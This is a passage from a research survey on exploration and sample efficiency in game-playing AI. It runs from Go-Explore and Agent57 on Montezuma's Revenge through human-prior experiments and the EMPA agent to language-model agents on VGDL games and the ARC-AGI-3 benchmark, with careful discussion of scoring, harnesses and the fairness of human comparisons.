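Ecoffet and colleagues blame two further failures for the poor results of novelty bonuses. In the first, which they call detachment, the agent loses track of a promising place it has already reached. Suppose it starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then wanders into the eastern one and explores all of it. It has already used up the bonus along the first half of the western maze, so nothing draws it back to the unexplored half. Training on the eastern maze may also have erased the route from its network.

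In derailment, the agent's policy still leads to the promising place, but its own random actions take it off the route. If each action has a 1% chance of being random and any random action spoils the attempt, the agent completes a 100-action route 37% of the time and a 500-action route 0.7% of the time. Less randomness would make the return more reliable, but the agent would discover less when it arrived.

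Go-Explore, the method that Ecoffet and colleagues designed in response, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It can't store every screen, so it shrinks each one to a tiny grey image, 11 by 8 pixels in the first version, and treats all screens that shrink to the same image as one "cell". The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring cells that the search has visited less often.
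2. Return to it without exploring, by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the explorer keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new one is shorter or scores more.

The result is a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds exactly as before. A second phase, robustification, turns this list into a policy that can handle randomness in the game. Training starts near the end of a successful route, and once the agent can finish reliably from there, the starting point moves further back. Salimans and Chen had used the same backward method with a route recorded from a human player, whereas Go-Explore finds the routes itself.

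In *First return, then explore* (2020), the team's later and fuller study, the final policies averaged 43,791 points, nearly four times the best previous result under the same test conditions. When the team used cells that recorded the explorer's position, room, level and keys instead of a shrunken image, the mean rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The score therefore depends heavily on what the cells record, and someone who understands the game had to choose what the better ones should record.

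| Method | Frames | Same play at 60 frames a second | Score | Loads saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 39 days | 0 | no |
| Count-based bonus | 100 million | 19 days | 6,600 (best run) | no |
| RND | 1.97 billion | 380 days | 8,152 | no |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | about 30 billion | 16 years | 43,791 | yes |
| Go-Explore, position and keys | about 20 billion | 11 years | 1,731,645 | yes |

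The Go-Explore totals include ten exploration runs for each final policy, because robustification trained the policy using the best route from each run. Each exploration run took 1 or 2 billion frames, and robustification took another 10 billion. Go-Explore got further than RND, but it used at least ten times as much play.

### Playing without saved states

When Uber first announced Go-Explore in 2018, Irpan (2018) called the headlines "eye-popping" and noted the controversy around the results. Much of the argument was about whether an agent should be allowed to load saved states. Loading a state lets the agent return to an earlier point without repeating the steps that led there, so it can't fail on the way. A person who misses a jump has to replay everything before it, and a robot that drops a cup can't reload the moment before. The defence is that much robot training happens in simulation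 anyway, where saving and loading are easy.

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that has to walk back to a cell instead of loading a saved state. It trains a policy to follow the stored route from cell to cell, with a small reward for each one it reaches. The policy also helps with exploring, because once it can cross a kind of obstacle, it doesn't need to rediscover how by luck. It found about four times as many new cells as random actions did. This version averaged 97,728 points, far more than RND, though it used the cells with position and keys. With the same kind of cells, the version that loads saved states scored almost 18 times as much. Scores were still rising when training stopped, so the difference may overstate how much walking back lowers the score in the long run.

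Agent57, from Badia and colleagues' coin-room paper, plays without saved states or game-specific cells. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It learns 32 policies at once, from some that strongly favour novelty to others that pursue only points, and a separate controller learns which to use as training progresses. Its exploration bonus multiplies a long-term novelty measure from RND by a short-term one that resets every episode. The reset makes familiar routes worth travelling again in each episode, which should reduce detachment.

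Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or 2.6 years of play. Montezuma's Revenge took longer, and Skiing, the last game it passed, took 78 billion frames, or 41 years. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Badia's team tested Agent57 under mostly deterministic conditions, which are easier than the tests of Go-Explore's final policies, where actions were repeated at random. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) shows that some of this experience was unnecessary. On Bowling, for example, its agent scored 262 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 240 after 90 billion.

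### What a first-time player sees

The human benchmark of 4,753 points appears to come from the same set of scores as those for the other Atari games, in which the player had about two hours of practice. RND had roughly 4,600 times as much practice. In *Human learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recorded learning curves on four games and found that untrained players learn to play well within minutes. On Venture, another game with rare rewards, the participants immediately outscored a version of DQN that had played for 10 to 40 million frames, or two to eight days. Montezuma's Revenge was not one of the four games, so the study is only indirect evidence of how fast a newcomer would get through the game's later rooms.

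In the first room, at least, people's advantage comes from sticking with an action. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) notes that a person's successive actions are strongly correlated. Someone who decides to go left holds the joystick left, whereas a random agent picks again from 18 actions every fifteenth of a second. Go-Explore crudely imitates this human habit by repeating actions.

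A newcomer can also guess from the picture that ladders are for climbing, that a skull is dangerous, and that a key is worth fetching because there are locked doors near the start. The key gives the person a goal long before it earns any points, so they aren't really facing a sparse reward. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) measured how much people rely on such clues by redrawing the ladders, enemies and keys in a game built to resemble Montezuma's Revenge.

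### The game in 2025 and 2026

Current methods still differ on whether to load saved states. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, load them freely. Their method, GowU, runs a group of game copies in parallel and takes random actions in each for a few steps. Whenever the explorer dies in one copy, GowU replaces that copy with a duplicate of the one with the most points or, in a tie, the highest RND error. If the explorer dies in all the copies together, GowU returns them to earlier saved states and tries again. The backward method trains a policy on the routes only after the search is over.

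Mhammedi and Cohan report that this search needs about a tenth as much play as ordinary curiosity methods. They also claim by far the best scores so far on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge. They accept that loading arbitrary states is often impractical on physical machines.

Other recent work still gives the search a lot of help. *TopoExplore* (2026) reads the level, room, keys and position directly from the console's memory and recognises doors by a hand-coded colour. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method only in the first room, where the maximum score is 400. It describes the room to its planner using four named locations and whether the explorer has the key.

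*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tests an agent called Wayfarer under conditions closer to a person's. Wayfarer plays in one continuous stream, and each new game starts from the beginning. It learns skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room, and can choose a whole skill as a single action. To find these skills, it learns which features of its experience change slowly, such as its position in a maze, where getting from one region to another takes many steps. For each feature, Wayfarer trains one skill to increase it and another to decrease it. These skills tend to carry it between regions that an agent playing randomly would rarely travel between.

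A countdown timer also changes slowly, so a skill could earn its internal reward while the explorer stood still. This resembles the noisy-television problem, except that the distraction is a clock rather than static. Wayfarer counters it by training its features to help identify the agent's actions, which favours the parts of the screen the agent controls. Lintunen and Machado claim the best results among single-stream agents on ten difficult Atari games, with some of the largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge.

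Learning from few steps remains difficult. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a method that rewards an agent for improving its predictions, rather than for prediction error, began to score within 20 million steps. RND needed 50 million, and a reimplementation of Never Give Up, the agent from which Badia and colleagues developed Agent57, had earned nothing by then. Even 20 million steps is 200 times the number allowed in Atari 100k. A random agent that finds one key per half a million steps would finish that two-hour test without any reward about four times out of five.

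## Games with hidden rules or disguised objects: what people already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* used a game with ladders, spikes, an angry pink creature, a key and a door in place of Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers redrew their game in several ways to hide what the pictures normally reveal, but kept the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same. They then measured how long people took to finish each version.

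### Taking the clues away

A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. They knew that the arrow keys controlled the game and that they should finish as quickly as possible, but nobody told them the goal. The game ended when a player took the key and reached the door. Touching the creature, jumping on a spike or falling off the bottom sent the player back to the start.

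| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space, so platforms and ladders don't stand out | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (ice cream for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
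| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual clue to objects, their meaning, surfaces or similarity | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly every player fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Plain blocks still stand out from the background, so players could try each one in turn. Adding decoy blocks made this much harder and raised the average time from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. The researchers suggest that knowing that distinct objects are worth visiting may matter more than knowing what the objects are.

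Players also assume that things that look alike behave alike. Someone who discovers that one texture is a ladder can recognize the other ladders by their look. When every platform and ladder had its own texture, players had to learn about each one separately, and their time rose from 4.7 to 7.6 minutes.

Hiding all the visual clues together raised the average time to finish the game from under two minutes to about 20, and the players' paths looked almost random. This average probably understates the difficulty, because the time limit was 30 minutes and many people gave up before finishing. The researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing.

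These players could still rely on much of what they already knew, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the character left. Turning the screen on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the average time for the original game to nearly three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Players also knew that they were in a game and that they could reach its end. The researchers tried a version that hid every visual clue, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and found it extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

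### The same disguises for an agent

The redrawn screens might be harder for any learner to make sense of. To test this, the researchers had a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus play a game with similar disguises. The full game was too hard for agents of the time, so they used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess.

Forty people finished the small game in just under a minute, or about 3,000 actions. Another forty, who saw it with uninformative textures, needed two minutes and 6,500 actions. The agent took about 4 million actions with both versions. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect its performance. This is good evidence that people slowed down because they lost clues, not because the screens had become more complex.

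The agent needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. It used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so tends to treat similar patches the same way. An agent that supposedly starts from nothing therefore has at least one of the human players' assumptions built in. The step counts are averages over successful runs only, so they don't show how often the agent failed.

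Together, the two experiments give a rough idea of how much of the gap between people and the agent visual clues explain. On the small game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people who saw the normal pictures, and about 600 times as many as people who saw the new textures. On the larger game, hiding every visual clue slowed people elevenfold. If it slowed them as much on the small game, they would need about 33,000 actions, and the agent would still need about 120 times as many. This estimate applies a result from one game to another, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from knowledge the players kept or from how people learn. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

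Prior knowledge can also mislead. The team made another small game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### EMPA: a program that starts with a theory of games

If people learn quickly because they expect a game to consist of objects that follow rules, a program with the same expectation should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA). It plays simple games on a grid and tries to work out their rules.

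The games are written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A VGDL description specifies the classes of object and how each one moves, what happens when objects of two classes touch, and when the player wins or loses. For example, the player might pick up a key by touching it and win when no flags remain. With only ten classes of object, EMPA's version of the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games.

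EMPA starts by treating all these rule sets as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here θ is a set of rules, s is the sequence of game states so far and a is the sequence of actions. All rule sets start out equally probable, so p(θ) has no effect, and a rule set gains probability only by predicting what happens. At each step, it scores 1 − ε if its rules account for every collision and ε, a small number, if they don't. With ε = 0.01, one failure makes a rule set 99 times less likely relative to one that predicted the event.

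EMPA can learn the rules for each pair of classes separately, so it doesn't have to score 10³⁷ rule sets one by one. Ten classes make only 45 pairs of different classes. EMPA also assumes that objects of the same class always behave the same way, so a single collision reveals most of what there is to know about a pair. The saving is like that from testing single moves instead of whole routes on the robot's tiled floor.

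When an event contradicts a rule that EMPA has learned, EMPA revises the rule by adding the simplest condition that fits. For example, if a door that blocked the player before now lets them through, the new rule might be that the door blocks the player unless they are holding a key.

EMPA's exploration follows from the same assumptions. It looks for pairs of object classes whose members it has never seen touch and plans how to bring them together, even if this takes many moves. When the player picks something up, EMPA tests the player's contacts with other objects again, since carrying a key may change what a door does. Once it learns that it can remove one object of a class, it tries to remove them all, because this might win or lose the game.

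To plan, EMPA uses its most probable rule set to simulate the result of each possible action, then looks further ahead from the most promising result. It usually simulates up to 1,000 states, and doubles this limit if it repeatedly fails to find a plan. Rewarding only simulated wins would give the search little guidance, so EMPA also rewards partial progress, such as collecting one of five diamonds, and moving closer to the next one. It discards simulated states that contain nothing new. After each real move, it plans again if its own position or that of a nearby danger differs from what it predicted.

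### How much of EMPA is built in

EMPA receives a list of objects and their locations, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize objects in images. From the start, it can also identify the object it controls and the walls, but it has no built-in rule that walls block movement. It assumes that objects affect one another only by touching, that a touch has one of 14 kinds of effect, and that a game ends when the number of objects in some class reaches zero. Its planner also has special ways of handling projectiles and things the player can carry.

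EMPA's biggest advantage is that it searches for rules in the same language people used to write the games, so the correct rules are nearly always among the possibilities it considers. A human player has no such guarantee. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

For the comparison with people, Tsividis and colleagues used 27 basic games and their variants, 90 games in all. They recruited 300 people, who each played six games, so each game had 20 players. The players saw only coloured squares, and the colours differed between players. They knew which keys to use and that they should figure out how each game worked. The squares hid what the objects were, but players could still see separate objects and recognise similar ones.

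The team measured learning efficiency as the share of a game's levels that a player won, multiplied by levels won per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human score, above or below, on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of them. A factor of ten is a generous definition of a match. Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

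In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, then goes through a door. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as a typical person. Double DQN won the first level equally fast, but needed 250,000 steps to get through two levels and never won the other three. People and EMPA usually touched deadly objects only a few times, while Double DQN often touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

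People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions. At that point Double DQN was still choosing about 99% of its actions at random, because its exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first 100,000 steps. During those first 1,000 actions, the comparison is therefore mostly between informed play and random play. The team also tried reducing exploration over much shorter schedules, which worked less well.

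Tsividis and colleagues also tested EMPA with parts removed. When they replaced its planned contacts with epsilon-greedy exploration, it failed on many games, even though it still had the rule language and the planner. Knowing what kinds of rules to expect helps an agent little if it rarely reaches the objects it needs to test. The team allowed EMPA up to 24 hours of computing time per game, and the games waited for it to move, whereas they kept moving for the human players.

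### Giving players knowledge instead of taking it away

In a later study, *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) gave some players extra knowledge instead of hiding it. They randomly assigned 120 people to three equal groups and had them play ten VGDL games, again shown as coloured squares. One group learned only by playing, while the other two also read advice from an earlier player, either a person or a program.

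The program, like EMPA, learns a theory of the game. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, favours simple ones, and explores where they predict different outcomes. To use advice, it uses a language model to estimate how likely someone who believed a given set of rules would be to write those words. "Avoid yellow" thus raises the probability of rule sets in which yellow kills the player.

Without advice, the typical person solved nine of the ten games within ten lives, and the program solved all ten. (Players had 15 lives according to the methods section, but the results cover ten.) Double DQN solved no levels, probably because ten lives gave it too little experience to learn anything useful. This result confirms that it learns slowly but doesn't measure how slowly.

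The team also tested a planner that already knew the true rules. It solved most games in its first life, which suggests that the program used most of its other lives to learn the rules rather than to plan. People's results also depended on quick reactions. In one game, where the player has to protect other characters from an attacker, the program typically won all four levels, while the typical person won none.

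Human advice reduced the typical number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. Because advice was assigned at random, this is direct evidence that knowledge from outside the game speeds up human learning. Advice helped most when a game had hidden mechanics or many dangers, and least when it depended on fast reactions. False advice could also do harm. One person and one program read a false warning about harmless green squares and avoided them for three rounds, while others touched them about five times in those rounds.

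Colas and colleagues also let a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, play the games directly. It never won more than one level of any game, and in seven of the ten it often won none.

### Language models that reason between moves

Newer language models do much better. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with people, EMPA, Double DQN and EfficientZero V2 on VGDL games. It used pretrained models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families as agents, which choose actions step by step and adapt using the text in their input, without changing their weights.

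The human results came from 32 people who had played in a brain scanner for an earlier study. Each played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. The level restarted after each win or loss until time ran out, and then the next level began, whether or not the player had won. Later levels added new rules. The paper counts twelve games because it treats two groups of participants separately, but the groups shared five of their six games, so there were seven different games.

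The language models received each state of the game as text listing the colour and position of every object. They wrote out their reasoning and then chose an action. The reasoning and actions stayed in the conversation, so a model could reread and revise its earlier ideas. In a run of Bait, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote long passages when an attempt began or something new happened, and much shorter ones while carrying out a plan.

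People won 75% of their attempts at a level (1,303 of 1,728). EMPA won 64% and Double DQN 28%. The language models ranged from 11% for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, to 65% for DeepSeek V3.2. Without written reasoning, no language model won more than 31%, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell to 18%.

The paper's appendix gives different percentages and the number of steps each player needed to win a level for the first time. The step counts below are medians for each game, averaged over the games.

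| Player | Levels won, main text | Levels won, appendix | Steps to first win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 76% | 73 |
| EMPA | 64% | 54% | 312 |
| EfficientZero V2 | not given | 80% | 173 |
| Double DQN | 28% | 47% | 4,657 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 87% | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | not given | 85% | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 50% | 61 |

### Why the two sets of percentages differ

A language model had to win a level twice in a row before it could move on. The main text counts all nine levels of every run, so levels that a model never reached count as failures. The appendix seems to count only the levels the model reached. A model that won four levels and got stuck on the fifth would score 4 out of 9, or 44%, in the main text and 4 out of 5, or 80%, in the appendix.

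The results for Qwen3.5-9B fit this explanation. It won 12 levels in 12 runs, which is 11% of the 108 possible levels. If it also got stuck on one further level in each run, it won 12 of the 24 levels it reached, or 50%. People moved on every minute whether or not they had won, so their percentage is nearly the same either way. The main text's figures are a better measure of how much of a game each player could master, and by those figures even the best language model was behind the human average.

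Some differences remain unexplained. Leaving out unreached levels can't lower a score, yet EMPA's drops from 64% to 54%. In the table, EMPA won only 6% of levels in Bait, though it won every level of that game in the 2021 study. On Plaque Attack, where the player shoots advancing enemies, people won 49% of levels according to the main text but 86% in the table. A second appendix table is consistent with the higher figure. EMPA's row in particular should be treated with caution until someone explains these differences.

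### How many steps a first win takes

According to the appendix, Double DQN needed about 64 times as many steps as people to win for the first time. The gap was wider on Zelda, in which the player fetches a key while avoiding or fighting moving creatures. Double DQN took a median of 23,940 steps there, and people took 62. Botos and colleagues had tuned Double DQN separately for each game, trying 256 combinations of settings, and the step counts don't include the steps it played during tuning.

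EfficientZero V2, the planning agent from the two-hour Atari test, seems close to people at 173 steps, but that count apparently leaves out its earlier practice on three easier levels that the team designed for each game. When the team included this practice, EfficientZero V2's distribution of steps was even further from the human one than Double DQN's.

The language models were in the human range, with averages of 61 to 121 steps. But these averages include only levels that a player eventually won, which makes weak players look better than they are. Qwen3.5-9B has the lowest average because it won little besides early levels. DeepSeek V3.2's average of 71 steps is more impressive because the model won far more levels. The human figure has a similar bias, since it leaves out anyone who would have needed more than a minute to win a given level.

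### Winning again

A player who has understood a level should need fewer steps to win it again, because the first win also includes steps spent testing objects and making mistakes. People took a median of 32 steps for each later win, compared with 34 for EMPA, 40 for EfficientZero V2 and 189 for Double DQN. EMPA and EfficientZero V2 therefore played efficiently once they had learned a level, but Double DQN did not.

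The language models' medians ranged from 45 to 88 steps. Botos and colleagues traced most of the excess steps to models that replayed their first winning route exactly, including its detours. A model might go to the door, then to the key and back to the door, even though its notes already contained the shorter route from key to door. Smaller models also repeated old moves when other characters had started in new places. This repetition was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

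### How even the comparison was

The human players lay in a scanner and had to react to what they saw on a screen, with a minute per level. The language models read exact coordinates, could take as long as they needed, and could keep trying a level until they ran out of steps. The percentages may therefore understate what people could do with more time. Each language model apparently played each of the twelve games only once, so chance could have affected its results considerably.

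The models' instructions also included hints about how grid games generally work and how to discover their rules. In one run of Zelda without these hints, DeepSeek V3.2 still won the first level within about 33 steps. It wrote about 12,000 characters before its first move, mostly trying to work out which object it controlled. It then moved up, saw the dark blue square move, and concluded that this was the player. A single run can't show how much the hints raised the scores overall.

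The models' training data is a larger uncertainty. VGDL dates from 2013, and the rules of these games are available online, so a model may have read about them or similar games. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control for what the models already knew. A more direct test is to give language models newly written games, as the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does.

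## ARC-AGI-3: language-model agents against first-time human players

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on machine reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that it designed to be unlike any existing game. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The foundation first tested the games on members of the public, so it can compare language-model agents with people who were also new to each game.

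### The games

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. Agents receive a short prompt saying that they are playing a game and their goal is to win. After that, the only sign of success is that the next level begins.

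In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains that it designed the games to rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide and that some pursue goals, and left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. This removes much of what helped people in the previous section's ladder-and-key game, although players can still see separate objects and notice which ones look alike.

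To check that luck isn't enough to win, the foundation ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they never beat any level after the first. The first level is a tutorial, which random play may occasionally beat. In the public game LS20, it does so once in 355 attempts.

Systematic search is harder to rule out. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that uses no language model and no training, built for a preview of the benchmark. It keeps a map of the screens it has reached and the actions it has tried on each, then goes to the nearest screen with an untried action. With 4,000 actions per game, it solved ten levels across the three private preview games. Random play solved six, and an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1 solved five. A program like this can finish a level without working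 out the rules, but it takes a great many actions, which the foundation's score is designed to penalise.

### The human baseline

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 people in San Francisco (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458). The foundation didn't select them for skill at puzzles. In a 90-minute session, each person tried about nine games, once each, and received a fixed fee plus $5 for every game solved. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

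This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, individual players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played R11L finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's count. ARC Prize changed it after finding at least one level where an uninformed early choice could make the lowest count impossible to achieve. The change to the median, together with a small bonus for beating it, raised the scores of people and agents by about half a percentage point.

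### How the score works

For each level that an agent completes,

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. At 100 actions it would score 1%, but on the official leaderboard the foundation stops the agent at five times the baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

An agent can score slightly above 100% on a level, so an efficient level can make up for a poor one. The paper's text caps the level score at 115%, but its printed formula squares 1.15, which would allow 132%. Later levels count for more. In the paper's five-level example, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first, and an agent that plays the first four perfectly but fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

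Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, however long it takes, and neither do calculations or tool calls that leave the game unchanged. Action efficiency, on which the score is based, is therefore a form of sample efficiency that counts only experience with the game.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation doesn't publish. The table gives the leading scores from each stage. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model, stores the history and sends the model's actions to the game.

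| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries a model's written replies forward from turn to turn, so the model can leave itself notes, but it discards the private reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because of this GPT-5.6 Sol had to make sense of the game again at every move from a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

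OpenAI ran Sol again, this time keeping its reasoning between moves and summarising older material instead of dropping it, a feature called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the improvement is plausible, since a model that loses its plans after each move would likely struggle.

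The Provider Adapter harness uses the same two features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this harness raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. It also made the amount of reasoning before each move matter much less. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and its 62.7% is the figure to compare with 7.8% and 30.2%. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

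On that harness, Astra at maximum effort scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected agents to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

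### Writing the rules down

Astra's notes, which read like a compact private notation, show part of how it does this. In S5I5, a game with extendable coloured parts, one plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control. In WA30, Astra recorded the turn number, its position and direction, and that it was carrying nothing. The language models in *Reason to Play*, by contrast, mostly reasoned in ordinary prose.

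ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. For TU93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these runs separately from the human comparison because the human testers could not run code and had no notepad.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, build this way of working into the harness. The language model has to express what it has learned about a game as a program P:

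(predicted screen, new memory) = P(memory, current screen, action)

The memory holds what the program needs from earlier in the game. The harness runs every past action through P and lists the wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct the program. The agent then uses the program to search for a series of actions that would reach a goal, without making real moves. The goal may be to finish the level or to create a situation that tests an uncertain rule.

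When the agent commits to a plan, the harness carries it out one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. In one LS20 example, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but the key turns blue when it touches a colour-changing object. The harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the agent has a new rule to add to the program.

EMPA worked much the same way in the VGDL games, but it started with a list of objects and a ready-made rule language. Schema's agent gets only the screen and has to decide what the objects are and what to track. Its guesses come from the language model's pretraining.

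On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, where it could also run code and keep notes. With Schema it finished every game, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of Schema mattered by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
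|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose, not code | 58.8% |
| Plans continue after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

An agent with a correct program can still use too many actions if it plans badly. In one run without the search, the program had passed all 252 checks when the agent reached the fifth level of LS20. The agent then worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version.

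These scores are on public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones. Anyone designing a harness can also study them, so the gains may not carry over to other games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with a harness researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on BP35. Zeng and colleagues partly address this concern by testing Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Astra at medium effort solved 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it solved 21 with Schema and 19 without it.

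They also tried MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms and 100 gems. In 36 hours, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms, using about 28,000 actions. The 50 best human players had a median of 29 gems and 137 rooms, and took about 66,000 actions on average. The agent did about as well as selected, practised players over tens of thousands of moves, but the comparison rests on a single Schema run.

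### How much the scores mean

The most serious doubt is whether companies trained their models on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier benchmarks. In a test on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

Claude Opus 5's score raised the same suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller gain over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

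Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a conventional puzzle may not test novelty, and that one weak result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. So Opus 5 probably improved somewhat in general, and more on ARC-style games. Astra also came out after the format was public, and its score alone isn't enough to separate general improvement from improvement on ARC-style games.

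The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, which mostly works against the agents. Weaker players drop out along the way, so the baseline for later levels comes from the better ones. The testers' incentives, however, help the agents. Testers earned money for solving games within 90 minutes and nothing for saving actions, and trying a click often took less time than stopping to think. Like the testers, language models aren't told how the scoring works, but they reason before each move anyway. Astra's 96% shows that it used fewer actions than successful people typically did under these conditions. People who were trying to save actions might have used fewer.

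Comparing cost instead of actions reverses the result. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Testers were paid even when they failed, so at the 42% success rate on the public games, each solved game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. Most of the human cost was for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. These figures exclude the cost of training the model.

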